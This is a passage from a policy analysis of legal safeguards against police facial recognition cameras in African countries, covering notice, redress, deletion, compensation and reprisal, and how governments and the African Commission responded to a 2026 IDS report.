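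A delay in giving notice can easily become permanent if the police control it. The oversight body should send the notice automatically on a fixed date unless a judge postpones it. The police would have to explain each postponement, and the law would set a final limit. If a full account would expose an informant, the oversight body could disclose the search and its legal basis but not the source.

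The objection is weak for most wrong matches, because the person stopped is not the suspect and already knows about the stop. Thompson's case is an exception, because telling him that the software had mistaken him for his brother could also have alerted the brother that he was on the watchlist. The police could still have confirmed the error at once and withheld the brother's name until they found him.

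### Access to the record and the right to sue

Once notified, the person needs to see the record: the two images the software compared, the similarity score and the threshold, the reason for the search, and who received the result. Someone whom police tracked for political reasons will care most about why the search was made and whether the same officer looked up other people from the same march.

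Giving people access to their surveillance records can conflict with privacy. If a woman asks for every recording of her face, the police have to search the archive for her face to find them. It is safer to let her request logged searches by name, or records of a particular stop by date and place. Deleting data promptly can also destroy the proof of a mistake, so the oversight body could keep a sealed record of each alert that led to a stop until the deadline for complaints has passed.

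Courts also have to let people sue without proof that anyone watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. The European Court of Human Rights let a publisher challenge phone interception without such proof in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), because the law could affect any phone user and Russia offered no effective remedy. On that reasoning, the lack of remedies that the IDS researchers found would help a claimant bring a case.

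Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police over their use of live facial recognition cameras. Nobody could confirm that the software had scanned his face, because the police had deleted the data, but they did not contest his right to sue. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found their use of the technology unlawful.

The constitutions of Kenya and Uganda let people and organisations sue over violations of other people's rights, so a campaign group could challenge surveillance cameras without finding a victim willing to come forward. In Mauritius and Zambia, the main enforcement clauses require a person to allege a violation "in relation to him". This requirement is much easier to meet for someone with an arrest record than for someone who only suspects they were surveilled.

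People who sue the police can still lose if the police hold all the evidence. A camera law could shift the burden of proof to the police. If a protester showed that police arrested her soon after she passed a camera with face matching, the police would have to produce the log of face searches. If they had no log, the judge could assume that they had searched for her.

### Deletion and compensation

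An order to delete a record can fail if nobody checks that the police obeyed it. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a wrongful arrest in Jacksonville that cost a man $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived. A deletion order for a camera network has to cover the watchlist, the face template, the case file and every copy that other agencies or the supplier hold. The court should keep one sealed copy until any claim for compensation ends, so that deletion doesn't destroy the victim's evidence.

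Deletion also does not stop the same error from happening again, because a man mistaken for his brother will still look like him. The police could replace a poor watchlist photograph or require a higher match score for that entry. They could also store the innocent man's template so that the system ignores him, but this would put him in a police database and should require his consent.

For short wrongful stops, a fixed payment would be quicker than a lawsuit. If police in Lusaka made 20 such stops a day and owed $50 for each, they would pay $365,000 a year. Taking the money from the camera budget would give commanders a reason to raise the threshold or shorten the watchlist. Someone who spent months in jail after a march needs full damages rather than a fixed payment, and prosecutors need to consider charges against the officers.

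Osorio's case tests whether a detective can be personally liable. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and ruled that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest. The judge also denied the detective automatic immunity at this stage, but has not decided whether he is liable. According to the complaint, department policy already treated a face match as only a lead. If that is right, the written rule did not protect Osorio, and the prospect of paying damages may make detectives take it more seriously.

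### What lawsuits have achieved

According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), Thompson and a fellow claimant sought judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, but the court upheld the policy in April 2026. The judges considered the general policy, not the facts of Thompson's stop, according to Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*. Officers can apply a lawful policy badly to one person, so an African camera law should let complainants challenge both the policy and how officers applied it to them in the same case.

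The clearest African example is the Kenyan petition over a neighbour's private camera. The judge struck it out without deciding whether the camera was lawful, but the petitioner could still complain to the data protection commissioner. A complaint makes sense for a dispute between neighbours, since it is cheaper than a constitutional petition and Kenya's data protection act allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. For police cameras, a statute could let people go straight to court whenever the police claim a security exception.

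In 2020 the Johannesburg camera company Vumacam sued the city's roads agency, which had refused to process its permits partly because of privacy concerns, and the High Court ruled for Vumacam. The company could point to a specific decision and show what it had lost, which a pedestrian under its cameras would struggle to do.

### Protection from reprisal

Filing a complaint reveals to the police who the complainant is and often where to find them. According to CMS, several activists whom the Kenyan authorities had monitored during the 2024 and 2025 protests were later abducted. This gives protesters good reason not to file a complaint at a police station, even though it does not establish that cameras led to the abductions.

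A law that makes retaliation a crime and forbids officers to add complainants to a watchlist will do little if the police force investigates its own officers. Hiding the complainant's identity is more practical. Suppose a student in Kampala believes that police identified her at a march on 3 May. A lawyer or campaign group could complain on her behalf, and the oversight body could demand the logs of every face search from that day. The police would hand over hundreds of entries without learning which one prompted the request.

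This protects the student only until she asks for compensation or for the deletion of her record, because the police must then learn her name. She may then need a lawyer and safer ways to communicate, and Wakabi wants civil society groups to provide both. If making a claim is too dangerous even with that help, a group can still ask a court to stop the practice for everyone, but she would get no compensation.

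## Whether governments and regional bodies responded

Almost every safeguard in the IDS report needs a government, a parliament or a foreign lender to adopt it. Nearly nine months after publication, no public reply from any of the 11 governments had come to light, nor had any law or resolution citing the report. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights addressed surveillance in a resolution in May 2026, and its torture prevention committee asked for papers on the subject, but nothing connects either step to the IDS researchers.

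### What would count as a response

Official reactions to a report differ in how much they prove:

- **Direct reply:** an official or company names the report and answers it, for example by disputing the $470 million figure for Nigeria.
- **Citing measure:** a law, policy, court ruling or resolution refers to the report.
- **Parallel measure:** an institution acts on the same subject, but nothing shows that it used the report.

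Government measures that resemble the report's proposals are weak evidence of its influence. African governments were already writing AI strategies and data protection laws before March 2026, and some would have acted this year even if IDS had published nothing. The date of a measure can rule out influence if it came before the report, but cannot establish it. Better evidence would be a submission from the researchers to a parliamentary committee, or a draft bill that changed after they testified.

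Similar wording is evidence of a response to the report only if it is distinctive. A government that made camera suppliers delete data by a fixed date would be following a fairly unusual recommendation, but a call for surveillance to be "necessary and proportionate" could come from the Commission's own 2019 Declaration.

Counting only measures that cite the report would miss some of its influence, because a minister who favors impact assessments has little to gain from crediting a British institute that accuses the government of repression.

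The table applies these tests to the main events of 2026.

| Event in 2026 | What the dates show | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| African Commission's 86th session | Ended on 9 March, three days before publication | None |
| Guinea's agreement of 13 March | Negotiated before publication | None |
| Nigerian parliament's hearing with ZTE, 14 April | The inquiry opened in late 2025 | None |
| African Commission's resolution on human rights defenders, 20 May | Ten weeks after publication | Parallel measure |
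| Zimbabwe's AI strategy, which campaigners criticised in June | Preparation probably began before publication | Parallel measure at most |
| Torture prevention committee's call for papers, due 10 September | Continues work from 2020 | Parallel measure |
| South African regulator's statement on police body cameras, September | Followed a police tender | Parallel measure, outside the 11 countries |

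### The search for a direct reply

Searches of the news and the press coverage found no government reply. The searches did not individually check the records of the 11 governments, the African Union, the vendors or the Chinese government. They also did not cover the records of the three regional blocs to which many of the 11 countries belong (ECOWAS in the west, the East African Community, and SADC in the south). English-language outlets could have missed a reply in another language, such as a minister's answer in Portuguese in Mozambique's parliament or in Arabic on Algerian radio.

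The lack of a known reply is therefore weak evidence that nobody replied, and it does not mean that governments rejected the recommendations. Officials may not have read the report, or may have preferred not to draw attention to it. Secrecy could also make a reply awkward, because a ministry would have had to disclose better figures to correct those from IDS. Nigeria's contract with ZTE reportedly prohibited public discussion, and Mauritius has cited national security when asked about its leases.

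Journalists may not have asked governments or vendors for comment. ADF, CMS and Khalid Bencherif's essay for the citizen media network Global Voices, *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, quote or cite the researchers and other critics, but none includes a comment from a minister, a vendor or a Chinese official, or mentions asking for one.

Companies and China's government have answered such accusations before. The German firm Dermalog publicly objected to the 2023 IDS report, and Huawei denied the 2019 allegations about its technicians in Uganda. China's government denied that computers at the African Union's headquarters had sent data to Shanghai. Each accusation linked a particular company or country to a particular project or act. The 2026 report's main accusation is about what African governments do with the cameras after delivery, so suppliers have less reason to defend themselves.

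ZTE spoke publicly about its Nigerian contract a month after the report came out, but only because members of the House of Representatives were questioning the company in an inquiry that predated the report.

No government reply to the 2021 or 2023 IDS reports is known either, though nobody searched separately for one, so there is no basis for concluding that officials have become less willing to engage. The 2023 report did draw at least one direct reply from a company, an objection from Dermalog.

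### The African Commission's sessions

The African Commission is the regional body best placed to respond, since it monitors whether states respect the African Charter. It can adopt resolutions, question governments about their periodic reports and decide complaints. Its resolutions do not bind states, but lawyers and campaigners can cite them.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights held its 86th session online from 23 February to 9 March 2026. According to its *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026), it adopted five resolutions, on artistic expression, the year's elections, a model law against torture, environmental information, and sanitation for women and girls. None of them could be a response to the Institute of Development Studies report, which came out on 12 March.

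The timing mattered most for Egypt. The Commission adopted its conclusions on Egypt's human rights record from 2019 to 2024 at the same session, so the IDS findings on Egyptian cameras came a few days too late for that review. States are supposed to report every two years, but in May only seven were up to date, 18 had more than three reports overdue, and six had never submitted one.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights could first have responded at its 87th session, which ran from 24 April to 20 May, with its public part in Banjul, the Gambian capital. The *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) lists five resolutions. One extended a fact-finding mission on Sudan. The others concerned human rights defenders, guidelines on climate change, and extra time for two projects, one on freedom of association and assembly and the other on informal workers. None of the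 resolutions or the session's six panels was about cameras or facial recognition.

Someone may still have raised the Institute of Development Studies report at the Commission's meeting. Representatives of 24 states, including Algeria, Kenya, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, made statements on human rights in their countries, as did 62 non-governmental organisations. The communiqué names the states but does not summarise their statements. The Commission also adopted a report on a mission to Zimbabwe, but the communiqué does not describe its contents.

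Kenya offers the clearest opportunity for a later response, because the Commission considered the country's 14th periodic report at this session. The Commission normally issues its conclusions at a later meeting, and could include a question about the legal basis for the cameras in Nairobi. It had scheduled two more sessions for 2026, in July and October, with the public part of the October session in Senegal, another of the 11 countries. The search did not cover the outcome of either session.

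The Commission also granted observer status to the Mozambique Bar Association, which can now make statements at public sessions. The association could use these statements to ask whether Mozambique's cameras were placed for political reasons.

### The resolution on human rights defenders

The May resolution on human rights defenders comes closest to the IDS report in substance. *African Commission Condemns Growing Attacks on Human Rights Defenders Across Africa*, an account by the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, describes the Commission's concern about growing surveillance, arbitrary arrests and the use of security laws against activists. The Commission asked states to review their laws on national security, counterterrorism and money laundering. It also wanted any limit on fundamental freedoms to meet the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and accountability.

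A government that followed this advice would remove one of the main obstacles to a good camera law. For example, if Uganda's parliament narrowed its vague security laws, police would find it harder to describe a search for a union organiser's face as counterterrorism.

However, Media Rights Agenda does not mention the IDS report, and the surveillance could mean spyware, phone interception or officers following someone in the street. The Commission has also worked to protect defenders for many years. The report could have had some influence, since the timing allows it and the researchers had a plausible route through CIPESA, which Wakabi directs and which follows the Commission's work closely, but these facts do not establish a link.

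As Media Rights Agenda describes it, the resolution also does not cover watchlists, stored footage or contracts with suppliers. A police force could comply with every request about detention and protest permits and still run footage of each march through facial recognition software.

### Three resolutions with a misleading date

According to Development Diaries' *As Africa Adopts New Digital Rights Resolutions*, the Commission adopted three other resolutions on World Press Freedom Day, 3 May 2026. They cover access to data, the integrity of online information and the public duties of digital platforms. Because they came less than two months after the IDS report, they could appear to be a rapid response to it.

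The date is almost certainly wrong. The 87th session was under way on 3 May, but the Commission's list of resolutions from that session does not include any of the three, and neither does the March list.

Judging by its number, at least one of them came earlier. Development Diaries identifies the resolution on access to data as number 620. Edrine Wanyama, writing for CIPESA, identifies a 2024 resolution on internet shutdowns as number 580 and the resolution on the 2026 elections, which the Commission adopted at its March session, as number 655. If the Commission numbers its resolutions in order, it adopted number 620 after the one on shutdowns and no later than March 2026.

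At its March session, the Commission was already reviewing draft guidelines on access to data, the subject of resolution 620. The article gives no numbers for the other two resolutions, so there is less evidence about them. But somebody probably publicised all three on World Press Freedom Day and the site mistook that for their adoption. Development Diaries complained that most large newsrooms had barely covered the event, which would be less surprising if the resolutions were old.

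Resolution 620 is still relevant to the safeguards because it supports people's access to the data that governments hold about them. Someone who has been wrongly stopped needs that access. A Zambian lawyer could cite the resolution when asking the police for the record of a face match, although it would not bind the police.

### The call for papers on torture and surveillance

The Commission's Committee for the Prevention of Torture in Africa has addressed street cameras more directly. Media Rights Agenda's *African Countries Using Digital Technologies to Repress Journalists, Others, Says ACHPR Committee* describes the committee's call for papers for its 2026 newsletter, whose theme is "Torture and Digital Surveillance in Africa". The committee noted that governments were expanding video surveillance and facial recognition in public spaces. It warned that several were misusing digital technology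 to find and monitor journalists, protesters and political opponents, exposing them to arbitrary arrest, secret detention and torture.

The committee's questions overlap with the IDS recommendations. It asked which legal reforms should come first, which institutions and skills were missing, and how to hold private suppliers accountable. It was particularly interested in export controls and in gaps in the rules for companies that sell surveillance technology to states.

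Hatem Essaïem, who chairs the committee, presented the theme as continuing earlier work. In 2020 the Commission adopted a resolution on a study of the production, trade and use of instruments of torture, such as electric shock devices and shackles, which the committee worked on with the Omega Research Foundation. Essaïem saw the same problem in surveillance technology, since some equipment has both lawful and abusive uses and its suppliers bear some responsibility. The call therefore has a clear origin independent of IDS, and Media Rights Agenda does not mention the report.

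The connection between surveillance and torture could help campaigners. The African Charter has no express right to privacy, but its Article 5 prohibits torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. A government can argue that an intrusion on privacy is proportionate to a threat, but it cannot defend torture on that ground.

Article 5 would be hard to apply to an ordinary street camera, because being filmed on the way to work is not torture. Lawyers would have to show that police used a face match to find someone and then tortured them, and the case against the Kampala cameras lacks even a named protester whom police traced this way. The committee also raised the idea that permanent surveillance can itself be a form of psychological pressure. That argument might fit an activist whom officers follow everywhere, but it would be weak for every passer-by.

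The call is for newsletter articles, which have no binding force. Researchers, including those at IDS, and digital rights groups could submit papers until 10 September. If the newsletter cites the IDS report's findings, that will be the first clear link between the report and a regional body.

### Guinea's agreement

ADF reported that the transitional council of Guinea, which is not among the 11 countries, signed a $56 million agreement for a new camera system on 13 March, the day after the report came out. A project of that size takes more than a day to negotiate, so the timing is not evidence of defiance.

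The council probably did not sign the contract at all. It is Guinea's interim legislature, and it votes on whether the president may ratify agreements that the government has already signed. The country's official gazette, in the Journal Officiel de la République de Guinée's *Special N°04 Textes Legislatifs et Reglementaires* (2026), sets out the steps for an unrelated World Bank loan:

1. The loan agreement was signed on 14 August 2025.
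2. The council authorised ratification on 25 February 2026, more than six months later.
3. President Mamadi Doumbouya ratified the agreement on 31 March, citing an advisory opinion that the Supreme Court had issued the day before.

If the camera project followed the same process, the council voted on 13 March, after the government had signed the agreement. The amount also fits a €50 million framework agreement that the government announced for the "Guinea Safe City" project, with Chinese finance and Huawei as the builder. At $1.12 to the euro, that is $56 million, so the two figures probably refer to the same deal.

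The report came too late to affect the negotiations, but it could perhaps have affected ratification. Parliament or the president could still have asked for an impact assessment in the weeks after the vote, but it is not known whether anyone did.

Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa*, reports that the loan comes from China's Export-Import Bank and pays for surveillance at 324 sites in eight cities. The loan works out to about $173,000 per site. This figure is not comparable with the cost per camera in the 11 countries, because one site may have several cameras and the price also covers a command centre and traffic control.

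The official aims of Guinea's camera plans are public security, emergency response, urban planning and governance. The plans include facial recognition and "behavioural analysis", meaning software that flags conduct it classes as suspicious. Some of the safeguards in the IDS report would not cover behavioural analysis. A judge can approve a search for a particular suspect's face, but with behavioural analysis there is no suspect until the software raises an alert. A Guinean camera law would therefore need a separate rule for behavioural analysis, or a ban on it.

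Shinn's figures come from an article in China-Africa Security Radar. According to the article's headline, the Guinean deal extends Chinese surveillance to "nearly half of Africa". The total is 26 countries, or 47% of the African Union's 55 members. It includes countries where systems are only planned or have stalled, so the share with working cameras is lower. At least 15 of the 26 are outside the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) study. One of these, Ghana, has been installing cameras with Huawei's facial recognition in Accra, the regional capitals and the ports of entry, according to IDS.

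### Zimbabwe's AI strategy

Zimbabwe's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2026 to 2030 is the closest thing to a policy response in any of the 11 countries. Its eight principles include ethical AI, transparency, data security and non-discrimination. The government based the strategy on national consultations and a UNESCO method for assessing a country's readiness for AI. Such work usually takes many months, so most of it probably predates the IDS report.

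The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) criticised Zimbabwe's national AI strategy in a press release of 23 June, which appears in allAfrica's *Implications of Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy On Freedom of Expression* (2026). Its main objection is that a national strategy has no direct legal force, so the principles are only promises. The government could still build the riskier parts, including centralised data platforms and AI surveillance infrastructure, without the judicial oversight that a statute could require.

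MISA was especially worried about a planned "National Reality Check Platform", an AI system to fact-check statements in the media and government communications. The strategy does not specify who would run or supervise it. Zimbabwean law already makes it a crime to send "false data messages", and MISA says the authorities have used this law against journalists. The country's Cybersecurity and Monitoring Centre is part of the president's office and has no judicial oversight.

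The government could fairly reply that strategies come before laws, so a planning document does not need to contain warrant procedures. MISA's objection is stronger if the systems are built before the laws are passed. Once ministries have connected their databases, a later parliament would have to persuade them to give up something they use every day. Zimbabwe already has facial recognition cameras, which makes it more likely that the systems will come first.

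Zimbabwe's strategy does not require the police to stop doing anything when it takes effect, so by that measure it is not a safeguard. It clearly overlaps with the IDS recommendations only on data sovereignty. The government wants Zimbabwe to control its own data and systems, and the IDS researchers want contracts that prevent suppliers from taking data abroad. Both would limit a Chinese vendor, but only the researchers also propose limits on the Zimbabwean police.

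Most of MISA's examples concern online speech and activity, so its press release is better evidence about Zimbabwe's general approach to oversight than about its street cameras. The opening sections of the press release do not mention the IDS report, although both MISA and IDS warn that people change their behaviour when they think the state is watching.

### Other laws, cases and purchases

The search found no new statute on public cameras in the 11 countries since March, but it did not cover their gazettes or court registers, so it could have missed a local law, ruling or purchase.

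The known developments either concern related subjects, such as Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and a Kenyan court's July ruling on website blocking, or began before the report, such as Kenya's plan to join the Malabo Convention.

South Africa's Information Regulator came closest to enforcing one of the safeguards when it objected in September to facial recognition in police body cameras. The case suggests regulators may respond faster to a specific purchase than to a general report, because a tender has a closing date and a named buyer.

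### Civil society and the press

Campaigners and journalists responded to the report quickly. The news agency IPS published the institute's own text on 17 March, five days after the report's publication, and Semafor reported the spending figures the next day. CMS published a briefing for businesses on 2 April, the CIVICUS interview with Wakabi followed on 17 April, and Jeune Afrique reported the findings for French-speaking readers on 28 May.

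Less independent checking took place than the number of outlets suggests. IPS printed the institute's text, CIVICUS interviewed one of the editors, and CMS relied at least partly on an article in The Guardian. The trade publication Biometric Update had been more critical of the 2023 report, faulting its treatment of biometrics. It opened its 2026 article with the researchers' own warning about digital authoritarianism.

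Some writers claimed more than the evidence supports. Bencherif wrote that crime figures "are not decreasing", whereas the researchers made the weaker claim that they had found no compelling evidence that cameras had reduced crime. Bencherif also wrote that the researchers had found cameras concentrated in areas of opposition activity instead of the areas with the most crime, but the other public accounts describe that pattern only in Mozambique. A minister in Senegal could easily rebut Bencherif's broader claim and avoid discussing the country's lack of a law on cameras.

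Bencherif's essay also describes a loop in which software flags someone as a likely protest organiser and officials treat the flag as proof. This is a reasonable fear about combining cameras with phone records and social media posts. But the IDS report covers only the surveillance of public space, so it is not evidence that any of the 11 governments does this.

The coverage concentrated on money, China and repression. Neither Bencherif nor ADF sets out the report's recommendations, although ADF quotes the finding on redress. The CMS briefing reports Wakabi's call for open procurement but does not mention that the researchers also want court warrants and limits on how long suppliers keep data.
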